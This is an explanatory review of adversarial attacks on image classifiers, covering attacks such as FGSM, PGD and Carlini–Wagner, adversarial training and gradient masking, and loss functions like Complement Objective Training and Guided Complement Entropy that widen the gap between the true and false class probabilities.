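# Loss functions and logit constraints for adversarial robustness in image classifiers

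## How classifiers are trained, attacked and tested

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat", "dog" or "truck". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which perform many steps of simple arithmetic using numbers (the weights) learned from labelled images. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that an attacker can make these networks give wrong answers by changing images too slightly for a person to notice. Adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to keep giving the right answer despite such changes.

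Several research groups have tried to make classifiers more robust by changing the loss function, the quantity that training minimizes. Their proposals differ mainly in how they treat the scores the network gives the wrong classes.

### Scores, probabilities and the training loss

The final layer of a classifier computes one raw score per class, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z₁, …, zₙ into probabilities that sum to one:

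pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₙ))

The class with the largest logit always has the largest probability, and that class is the classifier's answer. Take a photograph of a cat and a classifier with three classes:

| Class | Logit | exp(logit) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat (true class) | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 |
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.259 |
| truck | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |

Dog is the runner-up class, the false class with the highest probability on the unaltered image. The probability gap is the true class's probability minus that of the most probable false class, here 0.705 − 0.259 = 0.446. The logit gap is the same difference between logits, here 3 − 2 = 1. Both gaps are negative when the classifier gets the image wrong.

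Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the true class. For the cat, it is −log 0.705 = 0.349. Training adjusts the weights over many passes through the images to lower the average loss. Cross-entropy depends only on the true class's probability. If dog and truck split the remaining 0.295 equally, the loss would still be 0.349, but the probability gap would grow to 0.558. Some alternative losses are designed to exploit this freedom in how the wrong classes share the remaining probability.

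Multiplying all three logits by ten, to 30, 20 and 0, widens the logit gap to 10, raises the probability gap above 0.9999 and reduces the loss almost to zero. But it doesn't make the classifier more robust. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) points out that two classifiers whose logits differ only by a positive factor make the same decision on every input, which includes altered images. Robustness therefore depends on the size of the gap on a clean image relative to how fast a small change to the image can close it, not on the size of the gap alone.

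### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

An adversarial example is a correctly classified image altered in a way that makes the classifier put it in a wrong class. The altered version must still be a valid image and lie within a set distance of the original, called the perturbation budget and written ε (epsilon).

Most work on these losses measures distance by the largest change to any single pixel value, known as the L∞ norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe it as a cap on each pixel, with no limit on how many pixels change. Digital images usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers divide by 255 to get values from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore allows each red, green and blue value to move up or down by at most 8 of the original levels. A value of 120 may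 end anywhere from 112 to 128, but a value of 250 may rise only to 255 because the result must remain a valid image.

Budgets vary with the data. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They argued that each pixel means roughly "ink" or "no ink" and that people can still read a digit after changes of that size. Much smaller changes can be enough to fool a network on colour photographs. Carlini and Wagner report one extreme case on ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 classes, where changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel made a network err.

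Goodfellow and colleagues use a simple linear score, a weighted sum of the pixel values, to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. If an attacker moves every value by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score shifts by ε times the number of values times the average size of a weight. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. At ε = 8/255, the score can shift by about 96 times the average size of a weight, even though each value moves by only about 3% of its range. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they behave linearly enough for the same effect to appear.

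### The standard attacks

Most attacks use gradients of the loss, as training does. Training computes the gradient with respect to the weights to determine how to adjust them. A white-box attack, one that can use the model's weights and gradients, instead computes the gradient with respect to the image's pixels and changes them to increase the loss.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step: x′ = x + ε · sign(gradient). Every pixel value moves by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss. With ε = 0.25, FGSM made one of their networks misclassify 89.4% of the altered MNIST digits.

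The basic iterative method (BIM) replaces the one large step with many small ones. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) changed each pixel value by one level out of 255 per step. After each step, they clipped any value outside the budget and recomputed the gradient.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) works like BIM but usually starts from a random point inside the budget. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made this form standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The attack draws the starting point once per run, and evaluators often repeat the run from several points. After every step, PGD projects the image back into the budget. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) explains that PGD needs this projection because, with a random start and an unrestricted step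 size, the image could otherwise leave the budget.

*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the momentum iterative method (MIM). The method keeps a running total of past gradients and steps in the direction of that total, which steadies the search and helps it past poor local maxima. Momentum helps most in transfer attacks, in which the attacker computes the altered image on a substitute model and then uses it against the target. Images computed on one ImageNet network fooled a second network 22.8% of the time with the plain iterative method and 48.8% with momentum.

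The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to an image that moves it into a class the attacker has chosen. It minimises the size of the change plus a constant c times a penalty, which reaches zero once the chosen class has the largest logit. The attack uses binary search to find the smallest c that succeeds, because too small a value leaves the image in its original class and too large a value makes the change bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner compared seven penalties. Cross-entropy did worst, and they preferred one based on differences between logits.

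SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation) is a gradient-free attack that uses only the model's outputs. Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) use it in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. The attack adds a small random pattern of pluses and minuses to the image, subtracts the same pattern from the original image, and compares the model's outputs for the two altered images. It averages the differences over many patterns to estimate which direction shrinks the logit gap, then moves the image that way while staying within the budget.

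AutoAttack, from Croce and Hein, is a set of four attacks that needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set the step size automatically, one maximising cross-entropy and the other a ratio of logit differences. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest misclassified image, and the fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. The ratio avoids the scaling problem above because, in its basic form, it divides the logit gap by the difference between the largest and third-largest logits. For the cat this gives 1/3, and multiplying every logit by ten gives 10/30, which is the same value.

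FGSM, BIM, PGD, MIM and SPSA all work within a fixed perturbation budget, ε. For each image, they either find an adversarial example or fail, and the model's robust accuracy under an attack is the share of test images it still classifies correctly. The Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack has no fixed budget, so a high success rate means little without the size of the changes. AutoAttack mixes the two kinds, since its FAB component searches for a minimal change (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020, *Imbalanced Gradients*) while the other three take ε as given. Evaluators still report AutoAttack results as robust accuracy at one stated ε. The term "CW loss" often means only the logit-gap objective, which researchers also use in PGD at a fixed budget.

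### Adversarial training

The most direct defence is to train the classifier on adversarial images. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on clean images and the loss on FGSM versions of them, which they regenerated against the current model as it trained. The error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

Mądry and colleagues turned the idea into a min-max problem. Write θ for the weights, x for an image, y for its true class, δ for the change to the image and L for the loss. The aim is then:

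min over θ of the average, over labelled images (x, y), of [ max over δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem of finding the permitted change to an image that most increases the loss. The outer minimisation is ordinary training on the changed images. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD. This slows training, because a PGD attack of k steps adds k gradient computations to each update of the weights.

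Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attack they tried, and their best MNIST network kept more than 89%. The CIFAR-10 figure is low compared with accuracy on clean images, but when Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) attacked the method in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, they found nothing that invalidated its claims. By contrast, seven of the nine defences they examined from a single conference relied on unusable gradients.

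### Gradient masking

Robust accuracy measured with an attack is only an upper limit on the true figure. It counts every image on which the attack fails as a success for the defence, even when an adversarial example exists within the budget and the attack missed it. Uesato and colleagues call the gap "obscurity", which is the model's true risk under the worst permitted change minus the risk measured with a particular attack. For PixelDefend, a defence that processes images before classifying them, they measured 75% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under the original style of evaluation and less than 10% under their own attack.

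Gradient masking is the best-known cause of this shortfall. A defence masks gradients, intentionally or not, when it makes them useless to attacks even though adversarial examples remain within the budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) gives a geometric definition, in which the local gradient does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples.

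Scaling up a classifier's logits can make a gradient-based attack fail without making the classifier more robust. The gradient of cross-entropy is a weighted sum of the logits' gradients. Each false class's weight is its probability, and the true class's weight is its probability minus one, so all the weights approach zero as the true class's probability approaches one. An attack that uses only the gradient's sign still works when the gradient is very small, but it doesn't change a pixel whose gradient is exactly zero. Suppose the true class's logit exceeds the runner-up's by 1, and all the logits are multiplied by 1,000. The runner-up's probability is then about exp(−1000), which standard computer arithmetic stores as zero. Projected gradient descent (PGD) on cross-entropy would leave the image at its starting point, and an evaluator would record the classifier as robust whether or not it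 was.

Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model in which, at the original logit scale, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and PGD had little success. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the predicted classes, was enough to give a much more accurate and much lower estimate of the model's robustness.

According to Athalye and colleagues, an attack is flawed if one-step methods beat iterative ones, if attacks without access to gradients beat white-box attacks, or if random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss. A larger perturbation budget should also raise the success rate, and an unlimited budget should bring accuracy to zero, since the attacker can then replace the whole image. Transfer and gradient-free attacks are useful checks because neither depends on the target's gradients, though a transfer attack can fail simply because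 the substitute model is too different from the target. An adaptive attack, which the evaluator designs for the defence under test, is a more demanding check.

### Calibration, calibrated losses and compactness

Confidence calibration, calibrated surrogate losses and "probabilistic compactness" are different things. A model's confidence is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with probability 0.7 are correct. A surrogate loss is a smoother substitute for the number of errors, which training cannot minimise directly because a tiny change in the weights usually changes no answer and so provides no gradient. The surrogate is calibrated if driving it to its minimum also minimises the classification error of interest. That error may be the error on clean images or the error under attack, and a guarantee for one does not automatically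 cover the other. The term "probabilistic compactness" comes from Li, Li and colleagues (2020). *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints* proposes a loss that penalises each false class whose probability comes within a set margin of the true class's. Compactness concerns the width of this probability gap and does not measure how often the model is right. A model that gives every answer probability 0.99 but errs on 30% of images is badly calibrated, even though its gaps are very wide on the images it gets right. A model that always gives its answer 0.40 and the runner-up 0.35, and is right 40% of the time, is well calibrated with a gap of only 0.05.

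## Why adversarial examples land in the most probable false classes

An untargeted attack succeeds if the network outputs any wrong class. A CIFAR-10 image has nine possible wrong classes, but the attack usually moves it into one that the network already ranked close behind the true class on the clean image, most often the runner-up. Some researchers have designed training losses around this pattern. How strongly the pattern supports such losses depends on its cause.

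### How often the runner-up wins

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues gave an early description of this pattern in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples* (2017). They tracked a network's logits as the perturbation grew. In more than 95% of successful FGSM attacks with budgets below 50/255, the first false class whose logit matched the true class's was the one the network had initially ranked second.

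Li and colleagues tested the idea on the test sets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. They attacked networks trained with cross-entropy, using one-step FGSM and the iterative, momentum-based MIM. Finding the smallest successful change for each of 10,000 images would have taken too much computation, so they raised the perturbation budget in small increments. For the images on which the attack first succeeded at each increment, they checked where the network had ranked the wrong class on the clean image. They therefore counted each image close to the smallest budget at which that attack succeeds on it.

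On CIFAR-10, most newly misclassified images went to the runner-up class at every increment of the attack budget. Li and colleagues report a similar trend on CIFAR-100, allowing for its larger number of classes. As the budget grew, FGSM sent more and more newly misclassified images to the classes ranked third, fourth and fifth (counting the true class as first), while MIM on CIFAR-10 kept sending a high share to the runner-up.

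Li and colleagues suggest that FGSM overshoots. An image that withstands small changes tends to have false classes with nearly equal probabilities, so a large step can carry it past the runner-up and into another class. But overshoot is probably only part of the explanation. FGSM computes a single gradient at the clean image, so a larger budget moves the image further along the same path. If the network classifies the image correctly at one budget and incorrectly at the next, the misclassified image lies within one increment of the point where it crossed a boundary, however large the total budget.

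A likelier cause is that the runner-up's lead over the other false classes matters less when they are all far behind the true class. Suppose the runner-up's logit trails the true class's by 1 and the third-ranked class's trails by 2, and that FGSM closes these gaps at rates of 1 and 1.2 per unit of budget. The runner-up catches up with the true class first, at a budget of 1 against 1.67. If the gaps are instead 10 and 11, the third-ranked class catches up first, at 9.2 against 10. Images that are still classified correctly at large budgets mostly have large gaps.

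MIM behaves differently from FGSM because it recomputes the gradient after every step, while FGSM computes it only once. The cross-entropy gradient weights each false class by its probability, so for the cat photograph, dog (0.259) gets about seven times as much weight as truck (0.035). As the attack raises dog's probability, that weight grows, and the next step is directed more towards dog.

### The Lipschitz argument

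Li and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the pattern. It uses a Lipschitz constant, an upper limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. Write f(x) for the list of class probabilities on image x, δ for the change to the image and K for the constant. Then:

‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖ ≤ K · ‖δ‖

A small change to the image can therefore make only a limited change to the probabilities. Li and colleagues ask which misclassification needs the smallest change in probabilities, and they consider two cases.

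If the true class's probability does not fall, the runner-up must rise to match it by taking probability from the other false classes. This is possible only when the true class starts at 0.5 or less, since two classes cannot both hold more than half. If the true class's probability does fall, the total change is smallest when the true class loses half the gap, the runner-up gains the same amount, and the other classes stay the same. For the cat photograph, cat and dog meet at 0.482 after each moves by 0.223, while cat and truck would meet at 0.370 after each moves by 0.335. Splitting the gap always takes less total change than raising the runner-up alone, and the runner-up never needs more change than any other false class. Li and colleagues concede that neither route may be achievable in practice and treat the result as a lower bound.

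The arithmetic is right, but it concerns the network's outputs, and an attacker has to change the image. The probabilities must change by a Euclidean distance of at least 0.315 to produce "dog" and 0.474 to produce "truck". If K is 0.1, the inequality guarantees that the image must change by at least 3.15 to produce "dog" and 4.74 to produce "truck". Both guarantees would also hold for a network in which the nearest dog image is 10 away and the nearest truck image is 5 away. K is a single worst-case rate for all classes and directions, so it doesn't measure how quickly the probability of a particular rival class can reach that of the current top class.

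### Distance to the boundary

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, had already worked out a formula that includes this rate. Treat each logit as a linear function of the pixels near the image x, and write z_y for the true class's logit and z_j for that of a false class j. The distance from x to the boundary where class j draws level is then approximately:

d_j ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇(z_y − z_j)‖

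The numerator is the logit gap to class j. The denominator is the norm (length) of the gap's gradient with respect to the pixels, which gives the fastest rate at which a small change can close the gap. The formula is exact for a linear classifier, but for a deep network it is a first-order approximation that becomes less reliable further from x.

The class with the smallest gap need not have the nearest boundary. If the runner-up has a gap of 2 and a gradient norm of 1, and another false class has a gap of 3 and a gradient norm of 3, the distances to their boundaries are 2/1 = 2 and 3/3 = 1. The runner-up's boundary is twice as far away, even though the network assigns the runner-up about 2.7 times the probability of the other class. Rescaling all the logits changes neither the network's decisions nor these distances.

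These distances are Euclidean. When the limit is on the change to each pixel, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues replace the denominator with the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The reasoning is the same as for Goodfellow and colleagues' linear score.

Their attack, DeepFool, uses the formula to estimate the distance to each false class's boundary, steps to the nearest estimated boundary, and repeats until the network's prediction changes. This greedy procedure does not guarantee the smallest possible perturbation, but on ImageNet its perturbations were at most about a tenth the size of FGSM's.

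DeepFool therefore gives a useful test of how often gradient norms overturn the order of the gaps. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, ran it against four ImageNet networks on 10,000 images that the networks classified correctly. In almost every case it swapped the top two labels. The true class is expected to come second, because DeepFool stops just past a boundary. But DeepFool takes gradient norms into account and could have chosen a class other than the runner-up. It rarely did, which suggests that cases like the worked example above are uncommon in these networks. They may be more common in a network whose training loss deliberately widens the gaps, because such training can also change the gradient norms.

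Cubuk and colleagues give a statistical reason why the gap matters so much. If the logits behaved like independent draws from one distribution, the share of images whose gap to the runner-up is below a small value t would be proportional to t, while the share for the third-ranked class would be proportional to t². Halving a small budget would halve the number of images an attack could move into the runner-up class, but cut the number it could move into the third-ranked class to about a quarter. At small budgets, almost all the vulnerable images would be ones an attack could move into the runner-up class.

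The derivation assumes that logits are independent, which is not true in a trained network, and it replaces each image's rate of change with an average over the dataset. Still, Cubuk and colleagues found the predicted shape for the runner-up's gap on every dataset and model they studied. Lower-ranked classes had progressively fewer small gaps, though not with the exact exponents the theory predicts. The error caused by FGSM and PGD grew roughly in proportion to the budget while the budget was small. An attack aimed at the least likely class gave a much steeper error curve, with exponents of about 2.

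### Transferred examples on ImageNet

In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) measured which false classes a network predicts when an adversarial example made on another network fools it. They used five convolutional networks and two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and kept the 19,025 ImageNet validation images that all seven classified correctly. With PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, they produced 289,244 adversarial examples that transferred to another network. Each attack aimed at a selected class on the source network, and they call a transfer untargeted when the second network predicts neither that class nor the true one.

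For 59.6% of the examples, the wrong answer was among the second network's top three classes for the clean image, and for 71.1% it was among the top five. The true class ranks first in these lists, so these wrong answers fell within two and four of the 999 false classes, respectively. The paper also gives a count of 215,717 examples in the top five, which is 74.6% of 289,244 and does not match the 71% printed beside it. With either percentage, the wrong answers are concentrated in the most probable false classes.

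Ozbulak and colleagues set PGD's budget at 38/255, almost five times the 8/255 common in work on CIFAR-10, to get many examples that transfer. Their percentages are therefore weak evidence of which boundary lies nearest to the clean image. If transferred examples spread to lower-ranked classes at large budgets, as FGSM's did on CIFAR-10, they could be more concentrated in the most probable classes at small budgets.

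They also used ImageNet's category hierarchy to check whether the wrong answers were related to the right ones. The last column below gives the share expected if every false class were equally likely.

| Category of the clean image | Classes in category | Wrong answers in the same category | Expected if all false classes were equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
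| Hoofed mammal | 17 | 44.3% | 1.6% |
| Crustacean | 9 | 46.9% | 0.8% |

Canines have the highest rate of the four partly because ImageNet has so many dog breeds, but relative to chance, the concentration is far greater for crustaceans. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that many apparently successful attacks are plausible confusions, and they question whether mistaking one brown dog breed for another should count the same as misreading a road sign.

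This tendency weakens or disappears when an attack does not tailor the change to each image. Mopuri and colleagues examined a universal perturbation, a single pattern that the attacker adds to every picture. Across all 50,000 validation images, one network's wrong answers covered only 17% of the classes. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that alters pictures with a small image filter. At one setting, 39.1% of the images that fooled an ImageNet network were classified as "window screen". At a setting that allowed more distortion, the most common answer was "swing", at 20.1%. "Window screen" is very unlikely to have been the second most probable class for two-fifths of a varied set of photographs. The filter presumably adds a texture that the network associates with that class.

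### Similar classes as a rival explanation

The figures for dogs and birds suggest that networks confuse classes because the classes look alike, and that the ranking only reflects this similarity. Hou, Han and Li (2022) defend this view in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*. When they attacked a CIFAR-10 network with PGD, it classified over 40% of the dog images as cats, whereas an even spread over the nine false classes would give about 11% each. They argue that untargeted attacks are in effect targeted, because the cross-entropy gradient pulls an image towards the classes most similar to its own.

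Hou and colleagues' definition of similarity makes the similarity explanation hard to separate from the ranking. A network's final layer holds one weight vector per class. Apart from a constant, a class's logit is the dot product of that vector and the vector of features the network has extracted from the image. They measure similarity by the angle between these two vectors, and they found that the class vectors have roughly equal lengths. If the lengths are equal, the false class at the smallest angle is also the one with the largest logit, which is the runner-up, so both explanations predict the same class.

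The comparison needs a measure of similarity that does not come from the network, such as WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree by meaning. Mopuri and colleagues describe two DeepFool examples in which WordNet similarity differs from the network's, including a confusion between brain coral and jackfruit. The two pairs had WordNet similarity scores of 0.35 and 0.46, close to the median of 0.4 for all ImageNet pairs. But both pairs were among the most similar 5% when measured by the network's weight vectors, and in both cases the wrong label had ranked second on the clean image. The clean-image ranking therefore predicted errors that WordNet similarity did not. Mopuri and colleagues add that such cases are uncommon and that top-ranked labels are usually similar in both looks and meaning.

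Other attempts to use WordNet had mixed results. *Scratch that! An Evolution-based Adversarial Attack against Neural Networks* (2019) counted the queries an attack needed for each pair of classes. The paper suggests that similarity plays a major role in how easy an attack is, but WordNet's tree did not adequately explain which pairs were easy. *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* (2025) compared WordNet with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. CLIP was better at picking the false classes that are hardest to reach and about equally good at picking the easiest. This fits an explanation based on visual similarity, since CLIP, unlike WordNet, learned from images.

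A network probably ranks dog second for a picture of a cat largely because the two animals look alike. But the ranking is more useful than any list of similar classes for predicting which false class an attack will move a particular image into, because it also reflects the background, the pose and whatever else the network has picked up from that image.

### Attacks that aim at the runner-up

If the runner-up is usually the easiest class to reach, an attacker can save effort by aiming at it. Tariolle and Yger (2026), in *Opportunistic Target Selection*, tested this on ImageNet with attacks that use only a model's outputs. An attack that only lowers the true class's probability doesn't favour any of the 999 false classes. It may make progress towards one class and then move towards another, which Tariolle and Yger call class drift. To prevent this, they run the attack without a target for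 a short time and then aim at whichever false class is most probable.

They attacked 100 images on ResNet-50, a standard network, with a budget of 8/255. Their targeting method raised the success rate of SimBA, which tries one small change at a time, from 43% to 70%, and that of Square Attack with a cross-entropy objective from 81% to 94%. Aiming at a random false class instead cut the two rates to 14% and 53%. In a separate comparison, targeting the clean image's second most probable class from the outset worked almost as well as their method for SimBA (79% against 80%) and equally well for Square Attack (96% for both). Letting Square Attack run for five steps before choosing a target raised its rate to 99%, so the clean ranking is a good but imperfect guide to the best target.

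The cross-entropy gradient steers PGD and MIM towards the runner-up, so their results alone cannot show that the runner-up is easier to reach. SimBA and Square Attack use no gradients, yet in this experiment they did far better against the runner-up than against a random class, which suggests that the runner-up is easier to reach. *Analyzing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks in Pixel Space* (2021) similarly found that, for attacks that change a single pixel, the same pairs of classes were the most vulnerable whether or not the attack had a target.

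The choice of objective also affects how robust a network appears in an evaluation. Square Attack normally minimises the logit gap, which tracks whichever false class leads at each step. With that objective and a limit of 15,000 steps, it fooled ResNet-50 on 98.7% of images, and fixing a target class did not improve the result. With cross-entropy and no target, it succeeded on only 85.0%, so an evaluator who relied on that version would have overestimated the network's robustness. Tariolle and Yger expect the difference to be smaller on datasets with fewer classes, where the probability can spread across fewer alternatives.

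### Adversarially trained networks

Most of these measurements come from networks trained on clean images, and there is less evidence on adversarially trained ones. Cubuk and colleagues included two ImageNet networks adversarially trained on one-step attacks. At budgets below 0.2/255, the error of these networks grew almost in proportion to the budget, as it did for ordinary networks. This is expected if the gap to the runner-up class determines whether an attack succeeds.

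*Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks* (2021) averaged the logits over the correctly classified images of each class and ranked the false classes by that average. Higher-ranked false classes tended to receive more of the errors on both clean and adversarial images, and the pattern was similar in standard and adversarially trained networks. However, the ranking varied more from image to image in the adversarially trained networks, so the average ranking is a less reliable guide to any single image.

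Hou and colleagues report that the share of attacked dog images classified as cats fell from over 40% to 30.6% in a network trained with their own form of adversarial training. The errors may not have become less concentrated, though, because the percentages are of all dog images, and a more robust network still classifies many attacked images correctly. If it classified half of them correctly, for example, 30.6% of all dog images would be about 61% of the errors.

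More recent work leaves the question open. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) studied images that record many wavelengths of light at each pixel, and found that adversarially trained classifiers mistook samples from several classes for one dominant class. In one land cover dataset, a disproportionate number of bare-soil samples were misclassified as meadows. On ordinary photographs, the errors were spread more evenly across classes. This is compatible with the runner-up pattern, since different images have different runners-up.

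Tariolle and Yger also attacked two adversarially trained ImageNet networks, using 50 images. SimBA succeeded on 22–28% of them and Square Attack on 56–70%, and choosing a target made no significant difference. For most images on the larger network, the attack either succeeded within 100 steps or never did, so a better target could have helped on only nine or ten. The experiment measured how much choosing a target helps an attack, but not how often the successful attacks ended in the runner-up class.

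## The view that a loss which separates class probabilities can replace cross-entropy

If attacks usually move an image into a false class whose probability was already close to that of the true class, one possible defense is to train the classifier to keep the probability of every false class much lower. Three methods proposed in 2019 and 2020 take this approach. Complement Objective Training (COT) spreads the probability not assigned to the true class evenly over the false classes. Guided Complement Entropy (GCE) uses a single formula both to do this and to raise the true-class probability. The Probabilistically Compact (PC) loss encourages a fixed margin between the probability of the true class and that of each false class. COT is used alongside cross-entropy, while GCE and the PC loss are meant to replace it.

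### The appeal of changing only the loss

The designers' best argument is that a new loss avoids the extra computation of adversarial training. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Guided Complement Entropy*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2019) call this "adversarial defense for free". A new loss on its own needs no adversarial examples, and it adds almost no computation because it uses the same probabilities as cross-entropy. When they tried adversarial training with their loss, they used 40 attack steps on MNIST and 10 on CIFAR-10, so each update needed about 41 or 11 gradient computations instead of one.

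A new loss also doesn't require a different network. Some other defences add layers, combine several networks or train a second network to imitate the first, and Li and colleagues argue that this makes them harder to apply to new tasks. They also prefer a loss on probabilities to one on features, the numbers that a network computes just before its logits. Some feature-based losses pull the features of all images in a class towards a common centre, which they think may be unsuitable when images of the same class differ widely.

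Adversarial training tends to reduce accuracy on clean images, but both groups report that their losses roughly preserve or improve it.

Chen, Liang and colleagues explain why a wider probability gap should help by connecting it to the smallest change to an image that makes the network misclassify it. DeepFool's formula supports this unless the gap's gradient grows in proportion to the gap. None of the three losses controls that gradient directly, although Li and colleagues pair theirs with a logit constraint intended to do so.

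The papers on all three methods also show t-SNE plots, which are two-dimensional maps of a network's internal representations. The classes form tighter and better separated clusters than they do after training with cross-entropy. These plots are weak evidence of robustness. t-SNE does not preserve distances, so the width of the gap between two clusters doesn't measure how much an image must change to cross it.

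### Complement Objective Training

Cross-entropy does not constrain how the incorrect classes share the probability left over from the true class. *Complement Objective Training* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) adds an objective for how they share it. Hao-Yun Chen is the first author of both this paper and the GCE paper.

Write f_y for the probability of the true class and f_j for that of a false class j. Dividing each false class's probability by the total for all false classes gives its share:

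q_j = f_j / (1 − f_y)

The complement entropy of an image is the entropy of these shares:

H = −Σ q_j · log q_j, summed over the false classes

In the cat photograph from earlier, dog has 88% of the probability on the false classes and truck has 12%, which gives a complement entropy of 0.365. Entropy is highest when the shares are equal, which for two false classes gives log 2, or 0.693.

Complement entropy cannot train a classifier on its own, because it does not depend on f_y. It gives the same top score to a network that assigns cat 98% and one that assigns cat zero, as long as each splits the rest evenly between dog and truck. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore update the weights twice for each batch of images, once to lower cross-entropy and once to raise complement entropy. They also divide the complement entropy by the number of false classes so that they don't have to retune the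 learning rate. The second update makes training take about 1.6 times as long.

They designed COT mainly to improve ordinary accuracy, and tested it on translation and speech recognition as well as images. On CIFAR-10 it reduced the error of all five networks they tried. The largest relative reduction they cite is 12.5%, for ResNeXt-29. This figure compares the baseline's 5.20% error with 4.55%, the best of five COT runs. The average of the five runs was 4.69%, a reduction of about 10%. On ImageNet the error of a ResNet-50 fell from 24.7% to 24.4%.

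The main robustness experiments in "Complement Objective Training" (COT) used one-step FGSM, and the paper left more advanced attacks to future work. Chen, Liang and colleagues later found that COT gave little or no protection against several multi-step attacks. They suggest that COT's two objectives conflict because nothing coordinates their updates.

Flattening the false classes also trains the network to treat them as equally plausible, however much each resembles the true class. *Learning with Hierarchical Complement Objective*, a 2019 follow-up by much of the same group, calls it counter-intuitive to give "cat" and "truck" equal probability when the true class is "dog", and proposes a version that follows a hierarchy of labels. For robustness, the difficulty is that similar classes are often the runners-up, so a loss that lets them keep more probability also leaves them closer to the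 true class. Researchers are still looking for better targets for the false classes. Katsikas, Passalis and Tefas (2026), in *Your Dissimilarities Define You*, choose a target distribution that encodes how the classes differ.

### Guided Complement Entropy

GCE replaces COT's two updates with one. For a single image and K classes, the quantity that training minimises is:

L_GCE = f_y^α · [1 / log(K − 1)] · Σ q_j · log q_j, summed over the false classes

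The training loss averages this over all images. The sum is the negative of the complement entropy. Dividing it by log(K − 1), the largest value the entropy can take, keeps the result between −1 and 0 for any number of classes. Without this division, the loss would have a wider range on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and each dataset would need its own learning schedule.

Chen, Liang and colleagues print the formula with an extra minus sign, which must be wrong if the loss is to be minimised. Logarithms of probabilities are negative, so the extra sign makes the loss positive, and minimising it would push a network to give the true class no probability or to put all the false probability in one class. Their text describes the opposite, a loss that is lowest when the true class has probability 1 and that falls as f_y rises along the line where the false classes are equal. This mismatch appears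 in both the preprint and the published version. COT's algorithm, from which GCE takes the sum, also minimises the negative of the entropy.

The guiding factor, f_y^α, is small when the true class has a low probability, so the image has little influence on training. As f_y grows, making the false-class probabilities more even lowers the loss by more. The factor also removes COT's problem of giving right and wrong answers equal scores, because when the false classes are evenly split, the loss is −f_y^α, which keeps falling until f_y = 1.

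The exponent α determines how much of the loss's decrease occurs at low values of f_y. At f_y = 0.1 with equal false classes, the loss is −0.10 for α = 1, −0.46 for α = 1/3 and −0.79 for α = 1/10. With a very small exponent, the loss therefore achieves most of its possible decrease while the network still misclassifies the image, and raising f_y further reduces it little. Chen, Liang and colleagues recommend a value that is neither close to 1 nor very small, and use 1/3 in their robustness experiments.

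The choice also affects clean accuracy. They report these error rates, in per cent:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7.99 | 31.90 | 39.54 |
| GCE, α = 1/2 | 9.18 | 40.59 | 43.36 |
| GCE, α = 1/3 | 7.18 | 31.75 | 38.56 |
| GCE, α = 1/4 | 6.93 | 31.80 | 38.69 |
| GCE, α = 1/5 | 6.91 | 31.48 | 38.26 |

Tiny ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. With an exponent of 1/3 or below, GCE matches or slightly exceeds cross-entropy's accuracy on all three datasets. With an exponent of 1/2, its accuracy is lower on all three, by almost nine points on CIFAR-100. So the claim that GCE does not reduce accuracy depends on the exponent.

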